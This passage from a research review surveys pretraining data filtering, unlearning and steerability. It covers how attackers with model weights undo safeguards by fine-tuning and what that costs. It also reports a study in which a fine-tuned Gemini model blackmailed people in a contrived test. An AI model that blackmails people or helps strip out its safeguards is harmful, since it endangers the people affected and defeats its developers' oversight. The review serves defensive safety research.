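Harmful examples can also teach a model useful things unrelated to the harm. A photograph of a rifle on sand, for example, contains information about light, shadow and texture. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to keep this information while making what the model learns about the rifle removable.

One image generator has separate attention branches for restricted concepts and for everything else. During training, a language model splits the caption of each restricted image in two. For example, "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "An assault rifle", which goes to the restricted branch, and "A dark object resting on sand", which goes to the shared branch. After training, the developer detaches the restricted branch.

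The largest test used CC12M, a collection of captioned web images, and restricted 11 categories, including weapons and copyrighted characters. About 38% of the images fell into at least one restricted category.

| Training | Requests for restricted concepts that succeeded | Quality on permitted prompts (DPG-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| All images, ordinary model | 56.4% | 84.2 |
| All images, restricted branch detached | 13.3% | 82.3 |
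| Permitted images only | 5.9% | 79.3 |

The method recovered about 60% of the quality lost by training on permitted images only on this benchmark, but only about 30% on another. It also produced restricted images more than twice as often as that filtered training did. A developer who can't tolerate any such images would do better with filtering, while one who also screens the outputs might prefer this method for its better pictures. The main results measure what the model draws, but not how much further training an attacker would need to restore the deleted concepts.

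A smaller experiment with ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, tested whether the split has to be there from the start. The researchers took a generator already trained on all the data, replaced its attention layers with the branched design, and trained it on all the data again. When asked for restricted objects, the generator no longer produced recognisable ones, but 73% of its images could still pass for real images from the restricted classes, compared with 54% for a generator that had the branches throughout pretraining. The researchers suspect that the new layers adapted to the old network and relearned some of what they were supposed to leave out.

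### Whether more text on a subject makes it easier to unlearn

None of the studies cited here tests this directly. A direct test would pretrain several models on different amounts of text about one subject, apply the same unlearning methods to each, and compare the models on damage to other knowledge and on the effort needed to relearn the subject. Roland and colleagues, for instance, kept the text on their four subjects at 1% of the general corpus for every model size. Triantafillou and colleagues list a related question as unexplored, namely how large the forget set has to be relative to all the text that teaches the concept.

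The indirect evidence is mixed. More 4chan text, up to a point, made toxicity easier to steer away from, and Merullo and colleagues could edit a model's factual answers more reliably when the facts were common in its pretraining data. Both results concern what a model says, so they suggest that more text might make suppression easier, but erasure could well become harder. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that pretraining knowledge is hard to remove because the model has learned how each person relates to many other things, and more text about a subject would presumably add more of these connections. The developer would also have more examples to find.

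## Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The case for a clean base model is strongest for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. A user with the weights can often undo unlearning, but has to supply any facts the model never learned. The developer also loses less by leaving out these facts than by leaving out abusive text. A model may need some exposure to abuse to recognise it, but it can be a good assistant without knowing how to make a weapon.

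The argument for filtering is weaker if the filter also removes a lot of harmless science, or if a user can easily put the facts back. A model that was never trained on a subject may also behave unpredictably when someone asks about it, which could make it harder to control.

### A filter for hazardous biology

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text on hazardous biology. As a stand-in for truly dangerous material, they used the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that relate to biological threats but are fairly harmless in themselves.

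Their filter first searched the corpus for a blocklist of technical terms, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents published alongside the WMDP questions. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the corpus, were kept without further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then examined the rest, using less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

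The researchers compared two filters. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in the final 50 billion tokens. The weak filter differed only in those final 50 billion tokens, where the classifier reduced the share removed to 5%. Both filters erred on the side of removing too much.

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, while random guessing would score 25%. To better measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance.

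The filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one on the multiple-choice version, but circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more. Circuit breaking is a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when the text concerns an unwanted subject.

Filtering had no apparent effect on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, or on MMLU questions outside biology. But these models were weak for their size, because the researchers stopped training once the model trained on unfiltered data passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. Removing 8% of its documents might hurt a stronger model more, and the researchers warn of effects that standard tests would miss.

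### Training the filtered models on the missing subject

To imitate an attacker who has the model weights, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP documents for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as those with post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. This is consistent with circuit breaking hiding the knowledge and filtering preventing the models from learning it.

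The blocklist, the test questions and the attacker's training text all come from the same benchmark. The filter therefore matched the test unusually well, and a developer worried about a real threat may have no comparable documents to build a blocklist from. But the shared source also helped the attacker, who trained on exactly the subject being tested.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands. They expect getting the data to be harder than running the steps. Producing the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000, and text with real dangerous detail would probably be harder to obtain.

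The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false biology. They used a language model to rewrite the WMDP documents with errors, some subtle and some blatant, and mixed these documents into the last part of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions.

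### Supplying the facts in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. An attacker could therefore connect a filtered model to a search engine, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the text by searching may not need the model.

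Filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking mostly failed to answer even when the prompt included the abstract. They also resisted prompts containing worked examples better than models with filtering alone. But no combination of defenses worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. It could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive research only for users it trusts.

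### Weaker results from other filters

The weapons filter that Chen and colleagues tested at Anthropic had a smaller effect. They trained models from scratch on the filtered text, adding replacement text to keep the number of examples equal. In a medium-sized model, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%.

The model lost 2.9 of the 8.7 points it had above the 25% expected from guessing, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 33% reduction. The drop is large compared with the reported uncertainty of 0.4 points on each score. But the unfiltered model already knew little, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how filtering would affect a model that would do well on these questions. The model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, coding or prose at the chosen threshold. Stricter thresholds mainly hurt chemistry and biology.

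The experiment also shows that it is hard to choose a classifier in advance. Chen and colleagues tested six methods on artificial documents. The best was a large language model prompted with a description of harmful content, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines the share of harmful text caught with the share of flagged text that is harmful). A much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the whole corpus. But when they filtered the corpus with the small classifier and used the large model to double-check its decisions, a model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. Comparing classifiers on a labelled test set is therefore not enough, and models also have to be trained on the filtered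 text.

They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

Filtering had discouraging results in at least one released model. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model gpt-oss, reusing filters from GPT-4o, and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite gpt-oss as an example of ineffective filtering. They can't say why it failed where other filters worked, because developers rarely publish how much text they removed. Part of the reason may be that the model could still learn from the half that remained.

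Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for entire fields of science or engineering, and less well for niche topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. The two conclusions are not wholly independent, because O'Brien and Casper led the work on *Deep Ignorance* and the report relies partly on the same experiments. Filtering remains an open problem for subjects in which harmful and useful knowledge overlap heavily, such as computer security.

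### Filtering tokens instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tested whether removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents. They could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of related subjects, especially biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

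Medical content was spread thinly over the corpus. About 77% of documents contained at least one medical token, but the document classifier flagged only 18% as medical, and about half the tokens in those weren't medical. Document filtering therefore discarded a lot of non-medical text and still missed medical passages in many other documents. Those passages may matter because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, for instance, picked up some French from short quotations in English pages.

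Rathi and Radford found 600 features related to medicine in a sparse autoencoder and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features, so that it would cover "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Labelling a whole corpus this way would take too much compute, so they labelled a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on it. The classifier labels each token based on the text on both sides of it.

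They tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. In masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them, as in the masked version of SLUNG. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the token. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may learn something about medicine from reading them. Removal prevents that but leaves gaps in the text.

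Using 521-million-parameter models, the researchers varied the share of tokens they filtered from 3% to 50%. For any given loss on medical text, token filtering hurt the models' prediction of biology papers less than document filtering did.

### How to read the 7,000-fold slowdown

The most striking figures in the study are compute slowdowns. To calculate one, Rathi and Radford took a filtered model's loss on medical text and estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

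slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30 and token removal gave one of more than 7,000. With the amount of training text Rathi and Radford used, the computing power needed for training grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so these slowdowns can be converted into model sizes. On medical text, the document-filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters, and the model trained with token removal matched one with about 20 million.

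The 7,000 figure is less certain than the 30. The smallest model has 61 million parameters and needed roughly a nine-hundredth of the computing power of the largest, so estimating a slowdown of 7,000 seems to require extending the unfiltered models' curve well below the smallest model. Whatever the exact figure, the slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, in line with what Roland and colleagues found.

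Loss is also a somewhat biased measure here, because masking acts directly on it, so Rathi and Radford also tested the largest models on questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities.

The models trained with token filtering gave correct free-text answers to common health questions at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Many of their answers were fluent nonsense. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one model discussed temperatures below freezing. An answer like this reveals none of the filtered knowledge, but it is a good reason to want the model to decline instead.

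With models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. Labeling errors also weakened filtering. When some labels were flipped at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering clearly less effective. A developer can compensate for these errors by setting a low threshold and removing more text, which worked well in larger models but also increased the loss on everything else.

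A token classifier trained on labels for whole documents did only slightly worse than one trained on labels for individual tokens, so a developer may not need the sparse autoencoder.

### Filtering compared with unlearning

Rathi and Radford next fine-tuned their models on medical papers and measured how much text each needed to match the unfiltered model. They also tested a model whose medical knowledge they had tried to remove with the unlearning method RMU.

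At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model, the masking model 3 times as many, and the removal model 13 times as many. Larger models of every kind needed fewer tokens to recover as a share of their pretraining, but this share fell most steeply for RMU.

A test without fine-tuning would have favoured RMU. The RMU model's loss on medical text started about three times as high as the token-removal model's, but fell sharply within a few steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models improved gradually, presumably because they had to learn the material.

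The advantage of document filtering is much smaller here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it beat post-training safeguards more than tenfold. The two studies used different filters, models, safeguards and measures of recovery. Rathi and Radford measured when the loss on medical papers fell to a target level, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions. A model can reduce this loss considerably by learning the papers' vocabulary and style, so it may reach the target before it has learned many facts.

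### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

If a model needs training data on a subject to respond to it properly, filtering out that data should make it harder to teach the model to refuse questions on the subject. Rathi and Radford tested this on their chat-trained 1.8-billion-parameter models. They fine-tuned each model to refuse health questions drawn from a set of common queries and to answer ordinary requests, then tried it on new questions of both kinds. They repeated the refusal training with three random seeds.

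| Pretraining | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Token masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more often than for ordinary requests | Almost as often as for health questions |

The model trained with token removal was therefore easier to control than the one that had learned medicine. Document filtering made the model harder to control, and the researchers offer no detailed explanation. Scattered medical passages may have remained in its training data and blurred the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar subjects. The problem was smaller when the researchers trained the models to output a special refusal marker instead of a sentence, so it depends partly on how the developer teaches refusals.

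Rathi and Radford reconcile this with the evidence that toxicity filtering makes toxicity harder to classify. They explain that toxic text mostly uses familiar words, whereas a model only has to detect an unfamiliar subject to refuse medical questions. This doesn't require medical knowledge, just as a person can recognise Finnish without being able to read it.

Linear probes support this explanation. In the filtered models, probes distinguished medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as in the unfiltered model. Probes did somewhat worse on small models trained with token filtering, but the gap closed as models grew.

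The researchers then tested whether the probes could distinguish two branches of medicine, neurology and infectious disease. In models with 61 million parameters, the probes did much worse with token filtering than with document filtering or no filtering. Both branches are unfamiliar to a model that has seen neither, so a developer can't expect it to answer questions on one filtered subject and refuse those on another. This hardly matters if the developer wants the model to refuse everything about weapons, but it does if researchers or doctors need part of the filtered field. The result comes only from the smallest models, and larger ones may do better.

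The refusal test was also fairly easy, because Rathi and Radford did not try to jailbreak the models or check whether they still refused after later training. If the models refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, they might also refuse harmless questions about other subjects that are rare in the corpus, and the ordinary requests in the test were unlikely to reveal this. An attacker might get past the refusals by describing a dangerous topic in everyday words, but the model would still lack the facts to give a useful answer. This is the main advantage of removing knowledge over relying on refusals.

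### The price of putting knowledge back

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested how long the effects of filtering last in protein language models. These models learn from amino acid sequences instead of text, and developers often release them with open weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without data on viral proteins.

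Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left them about as good at predicting others. The effect grew with model size, as it did in the language models. At 650 million parameters, a narrow filter that removed 0.11% of the data raised the loss on viral proteins nearly two thirds as much as a broad one that removed 4.8%.

But further training on the missing data restored the lost performance. For the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor, cost $47 to $79, and used less than half a per cent of the computing power needed to pretrain it. Larger models cost more to restore, so cost might become a real obstacle for much larger ones, but a 3-billion-parameter model is too small to show whether it would.

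Filtering looked much better than unlearning because it was harder to undo, but Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would be cheap. A single fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would take about ten hours on an H200 processor and cost around $50.

Both estimates leave out the cost of finding the data. For proteins that cost is low, because most of the relevant data is public. For weapons knowledge it could be far higher than the cost of computing, as the $200,000 spent on WMDP suggests. The protection a filter gives therefore depends mainly on how scarce the removed text is. Filtering out rare expertise could matter much more than filtering out text anyone can download, which may delay an attacker by a few hours. An attacker who can collect enough rare expertise to retrain a model already has much of what they wanted from the model.

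In the protein study, Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model per setting, for 30% as many steps as the original developers of this model family used. The effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so longer training would probably have increased it. They also measured how well the models predict properties of proteins, not whether anyone could do harm with them. Their larger models needed more data to recover relative to their pretraining, while Rathi and Radford's larger language models needed less. It is therefore unclear whether filtering will become more or less durable in models of current size.

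Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering can't be a robust safeguard on its own and may need to be combined with controls on who can obtain the model or the sensitive data.

### Adding suppression to filtering

Filtering removes text on a subject from training, but the model can still learn about the subject from the text that remains. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of the removed text to train against this. It also uses medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and its models have up to about a billion parameters.

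They first removed the most medical 20% of the corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed documents, to make that text less probable under the model. Gradient ascent tends to damage a model's general ability when used after pretraining, but here the ordinary steps in between seem to have repaired most of the damage as training went on.

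The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical papers each model needed before its loss on such papers matched that of an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
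| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, suppression increased the fine-tuning needed by a factor of 20. Its advantage grew with scale, but Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting for the largest model, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. The loss on general text was almost the same as without filtering. Answers to biology questions worsened more, but less than with token filtering or RMU at that size.

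RMU again looked better before fine-tuning than after. In the largest model, it raised the loss on medical questions more than suppression did, but the model recovered with about a fourteenth as much fine-tuning text.

By this measure, undoing document filtering took 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and undoing filtering with suppression took about 20 times as many. Even the larger amount is only 0.01% of the pretraining data. As in Rathi and Radford's test, loss on medical papers probably falls faster than medical knowledge returns. When the researchers continued the attack beyond this point, the model with suppression still did worse on medical questions than the one with document filtering alone, but by the end it was no longer more resistant than the model with token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi suggest combining suppression with token filtering, which they have not yet tried.

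Glarou and Jaggi pretrained one model per setting, and they don't know whether the method would work for hazardous subjects. Their result complicates the case for removing all unwanted text from the corpus, because the model that took longest to reach the unfiltered model's loss had trained on some of that text as examples of what not to predict. They measured losses and relearning but not refusals, so it is unclear whether a developer could control such a model as easily as one trained with token removal.

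## How a developer could select a corpus by steerability

Developers already choose pretraining data by experiment, usually by scoring the base models. To select for steerability, a developer would instead score each model after trying to correct it. For one trait and a handful of corpora, pretraining the models takes a few thousand processor-hours. It is harder to tell whether the result will hold for a much larger model.

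### How developers choose a mixture now

*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open-development project Marin mixes its data. The team collected 152 open datasets, removed duplicates and benchmark answers, and sorted the remaining documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, for 200 buckets in total. They trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixes of these buckets. They fitted a regression that predicts benchmark scores from the sampling weights, and used it to set the weights for the large run.

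Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, tested each step of this approach while developing the Olmo 3 models. Their small models had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens. These models ranked mixtures much as billion-parameter models did (a rank correlation of about 0.90), while models with one million parameters were less reliable (0.73). For each benchmark i, the researchers fitted this formula:

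predicted error = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ · p)

Here p is the list of sampling weights, and cᵢ and Aᵢ are constants estimated from the small models' results. The developer picks the weights that give the lowest average predicted error, within a limit on how often training repeats scarce data. The researchers recommend at least 3(m + 1) small models for m buckets, which is 75 for their 24 topics and would be 603 for Marin's 200 buckets.

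This approach gives a developer no reason to keep toxic text unless it improves benchmark scores. Chen, Murray and colleagues got better results from mixing data by topic when they left whole topics out of the training data for some of the small models, perhaps because the best mixtures exclude uninformative topics such as adult content. A developer could therefore remove a lot of such text without applying a harm filter.

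### Scoring each corpus after post-training

To select for steerability instead, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a trait and two tests of it from different sources. Use one to find steering directions and the other to score the results.
2. Build corpora that differ only in the text in question, plus controls that add similar but harmless text.
3. Pretrain at least two models on each corpus from different random starting points.
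4. Apply the same interventions to every model and spend the same effort on tuning them.
5. Measure harm and general ability, and compare the corpora at equal ability.
6. Repeat the comparison for the best few corpora with larger models and full post-training.

In the notation used earlier, the score for a corpus D is:

h(D, ℓ) = the lowest H(a(M_D)) among interventions a for which L(a(M_D)) ≤ ℓ

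This limits the final loss instead of the rise in loss, so it also counts ability lost to filtering. The table applies it to the results Li and colleagues report for prompting, steering, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and shows the lowest toxicity score within each limit, chosen separately for each test. "RTP" stands for Real Toxicity Prompts.

| Highest loss allowed | C4 only: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | C4 only: RTP | 10% 4chan: RTP |
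|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.63 | 32.12 | 29.07 | 24.83 | 24.84 |
| 2.75 | 28.31 | 16.25 | 20.41 | 13.02 |
| 2.90 | 19.82 | 8.19 | 13.33 | 13.02 |

With a limit of 2.75, the mixture with 4chan text does much better on both tests. With a limit of 2.63, even weak steering puts the 10% model over the limit, and the two corpora tie on Real Toxicity Prompts. The developer should therefore set the limit before looking at the results.

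The usual regression doesn't fit these scores well. When a developer raises the share of one bucket and keeps the others in fixed proportion to one another, the score predicted by the formula from Chen, Murray and colleagues can only rise or only fall, but toxicity after correction can fall and then rise. After DPO, the ToxiGen score fell from 38.86 without 4chan text to 26.88 at 15%, then rose to 29.34 at 20%. Fitting a curve that can only fall would lead a developer to choose the highest share. More flexible regressions can represent a turning point but tend to need more data, and one based on decision trees still needed more than 118 small models to fit 24 topics adequately. For a single kind of text, testing several shares and plotting the results is simpler.

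Step 4 is also hard to carry out fairly, because nobody finds the best possible intervention. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Marin produced over 100 post-trained versions of one base model. The released version came out of a chain of 14 models, and most checkpoints got worse on at least some benchmarks. If a developer spends months post-training the model from one corpus and a day on the model from another, the comparison mostly measures the difference in effort.

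A developer might save work by ranking the corpora after supervised fine-tuning alone. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning, though it doesn't extend this to other model families. But Lu and colleagues found that their safety text made almost no difference until after DPO or reinforcement learning, so a developer could use the early ranking to make a shortlist but shouldn't base the final choice on it.

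### What a small sweep costs

The 4chan experiment, which used Nvidia H100 processors, gives a realistic price for pretraining:

6 shares × 2 models × 12 hours × 16 processors = 2,304 processor-hours

Pretraining would cost roughly $9,000 at about $4 an hour, the rate implied by Maiwald and colleagues' cost estimates. A control with harmless forum text at each of the five non-zero shares would add ten models and bring the total to 4,224 hours. Training five models per corpus instead of two, including the controls, would take 10,560 hours and cost about $42,000.

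The developer also has to post-train and score the models. Applying prompting, three strengths of steering, supervised fine-tuning and DPO to each of the 12 base models gives 72 corrected models. Only the 24 that use supervised fine-tuning or DPO need further training, but all 84 models, including the base models, need scoring. With 3,000 prompts from each of two tests, that makes 504,000 replies to rate for toxicity, before any human checks.

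The expense comes from the size of the models, because the computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Training all 75 small models for 24 topics would take no more computation than training one or two of the 4chan models. But a model with 30 million parameters can hardly follow an instruction, so it can't be used to test how well prompting or preference training works. Chen, Murray and colleagues avoid a similar problem by measuring the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, instead of asking it to write one. A developer could likewise compare the probabilities of a harmful and a harmless reply before and after an intervention. Nobody appears to have checked whether this would rank corpora in the same order as tests on larger models.

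At the size of the 4chan models, 603 runs for 200 buckets would take about 116,000 processor-hours. A developer can avoid this by freezing most of the mixture. Chen, Murray and colleagues kept the proportions among unchanged datasets and recalculated only the weights of new or altered ones. Over five rounds of changes, this gave 95% of the improvement from starting over, with 74% fewer small models. If the existing corpus counts as one block and toxic text as another, their rule requires only nine models. The researchers expect the shortcut to work less well when the frozen and new datasets affect the same abilities, as ordinary forum posts and 4chan posts probably do.

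### From one billion parameters to a full-sized model

Small experiments can accurately predict the ability of large models. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that Marin's scaling laws predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. No comparable law exists for behaviour after post-training, so the 10% optimum from the 4chan experiment is weak evidence of the optimum for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

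The optimum could change with model size and training length. Results from Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples of a fact, and the same may be true of toxic text. Larger models also respond better to prompting, so the choice of corpus could matter less for them. With longer training, the protection from a fixed amount of safety text may shrink, since it almost vanished in a model already trained on four trillion tokens.

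Large runs also change their data mixture during training. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the team updated the mix during the 18-trillion-token run and later moved to a second phase. A sweep normally tests fixed mixtures, so it can't show when to add the text. Timing made a large difference for Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents.

A developer should at least repeat the sweep at two or three model sizes and see whether the best share moves steadily in one direction. Tice and colleagues paid $35,000 for each run with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, so repeating all 12 runs at that price would cost $420,000. Training two models each on just the clean corpus, the best toxic mixture and its control would cost $210,000.

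### Whether to keep the share or the number of tokens fixed

A developer moving to a larger corpus also has to decide whether to keep the share of toxic text or the number of toxic tokens the same. For an 18-trillion-token run, keeping the 10% mixture's share would mean including 1.8 trillion tokens of 4chan text, while keeping its token count would mean including about two billion.

The evidence is mixed on whether to preserve a feature or fact's share of the corpus or the number of times it appears. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the relevant factor was how common a feature was relative to the others, which suggests preserving the share. Merullo and colleagues found that a fact became easy to edit after a certain number of appearances, regardless of when in training the model reached that number, which suggests preserving the number.

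Supply may settle the matter for any single source. Chen, Murray and colleagues limit a bucket's share to kN/R, where N is the number of tokens available, R is the length of the run and k is how often the model may read each one. They cite earlier research in which up to four readings did little harm. The largest mixture in the 4chan experiment contained about 5.6 billion tokens of 4chan posts. If that were all a developer had, the limit for an 18-trillion-token run would be:

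4 × 5.6 billion / 18 trillion ≈ 0.12%

A developer who wanted a share of 10% would need many other sources of abuse, and a mixed collection might not have the same effect.

An experiment could test whether the benefit depends on the number of toxic tokens or on their share of the corpus. The developer would train models on three corpora: 20 billion tokens of ordinary text plus 2 billion of toxic text, 80 billion plus 2 billion, and 80 billion plus 8 billion. Each model would be compared with one trained on the same amount of clean text. If the number matters, the two corpora with 2 billion toxic tokens should bring similar benefits. The first and third corpora, which have the same proportion of toxic text, should match instead if the share matters. Training two models per corpus would take roughly 5,400 processor-hours, which is little compared with the compute a wrong guess would waste in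 a full-sized run.

Until someone runs it, I would be reluctant to scale up by share.

Adding a small, fixed number of tokens of abuse risks little if they turn out not to help, because they displace almost no other text, whereas trillions of tokens would displace a great deal.

### Traits the developer did not test

A sweep selects only for the traits the developer measures. A corpus that makes abuse easier to remove might also make a model more prone to conspiracy theories or flattery, and a toxicity score would not reveal this. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Forecasting*) found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on data meant to produce one kind of misconduct also produced other kinds.

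A developer can partly prepare for new concerns by keeping every base model from the sweep. If a concern about a new trait comes up, the developer can correct and score the saved models again without pretraining new ones. This only helps if the corpora happened to differ in text relevant to that trait. The control channel of Castillo and colleagues, with its broad vocabulary of features, would leave more choices open until after pretraining, but it requires a different kind of model.

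### Steering in both directions

A better toxicity direction could also help a user who has the model's weights make its output more abusive, by reversing the sign of the steering.

Some traits can be steered in both directions. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) trained an adjustable change to a model's weights, using pairs of sentences that differed only in the words "honest" and "dishonest". With a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, one setting moved the score for honesty on moral dilemmas from 0.0 to 0.6, and the opposite setting moved it to −0.2. Prompts did not steer the score in both directions, since asking for honesty and asking for dishonesty both produced −0.4.

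The method was built to work in both directions, though. It was also imprecise, changing 47% of the answers to unrelated control questions on Gemma-3-1B. Simple activation addition, which is closer to the steering in the 4chan experiment, had no measurable effect on that test. Steering against a model's learned behaviour often damaged its output sooner than steering with it, but which direction was harder depended mostly on the random starting point.

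Nobody has shown that toxic pretraining text makes a model easier to steer towards toxicity. Li and colleagues steered their models only away from it. They also attacked the unsteered models with optimised prompts, which succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the 10% model. This difference is negligible, but both models were so vulnerable that the test could hardly have revealed a meaningful one.

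A developer could run the missing test without new pretraining by steering each of the 12 models at three negative strengths and recording how toxic each becomes at a given loss. If the weights will be public, the developer should consider the result when choosing a corpus, along with how much fine-tuning it takes to undo the correction.

### Steerability lost in post-training

Post-training can make a model harder to steer, so a measurement on the base model may be out of date by release. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. They trained separate copies towards each side of six cultural values, then tested whether each copy could take either side when instructed.

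The models were highly steerable at first, but as training continued, they increasingly chose the trained side even when told to choose the other. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and on topics absent from the training data. In most failures, the model also could no longer identify which answer matched the requested side. When the researchers trained the final Llama models only to identify the matching answers, both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models mostly kept their trained preference. The two tasks used similar wording, which may explain some of the recovery.

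This loss could be welcome for toxicity. A model trained to be polite might lose the ability to follow instructions to be abusive, which would partly address the worry about two-way steering. But it might also become worse at recognising abuse, which toxic pretraining text was supposed to improve. Dierking and colleagues studied reasonable disagreements and steered with prompts, so neither effect is certain to carry over.

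Clark saw a related pattern with internal steering across seven Olmo 3 models. Safety-focused training reduced steerability and reasoning-focused training preserved it, though Clark leaves a systematic study to later work. A developer should therefore measure steerability again after each stage of post-training, and try recognition training before attributing any loss of steerability to the corpus.

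### Text that labels miss

The candidate corpora in a sweep usually differ in text that a classifier labelled as toxic, which may not be the text that causes the behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) shows this problem in fine-tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, with answers either from another Gemini model or from the data used to train Olmo 3. With the Gemini answers, the model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it blackmailed people in a contrived test scenario, but it mostly did neither with the Olmo answers.

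The researchers then looked for the responsible examples. The confusion about dates seemed to come from the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini answers for just those prompts produced the confusion, and using Olmo answers for just those prompts removed it, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The same pattern held for blackmail and the 540 prompts that involved role-play.

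The researchers don't know why. Milder examples may have escaped the filter, or the model may have inferred from the remaining answers what kind of assistant it was and adopted that kind of assistant's other traits. Either could happen in pretraining, where a model reads far more text that hints at a trait without displaying it, but this experiment didn't test pretraining.

Selecting by steerability is less exposed to this problem than filtering by label, because the developer judges each corpus by the finished model. If the labels miss the relevant text, the developer will learn from the sweep that removing the labelled text didn't help, but not what would have helped. The candidates should therefore include both corpora that drop the labelled text and corpora that replace it with better text on the same subjects.

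### Forecasting as a cheaper screen

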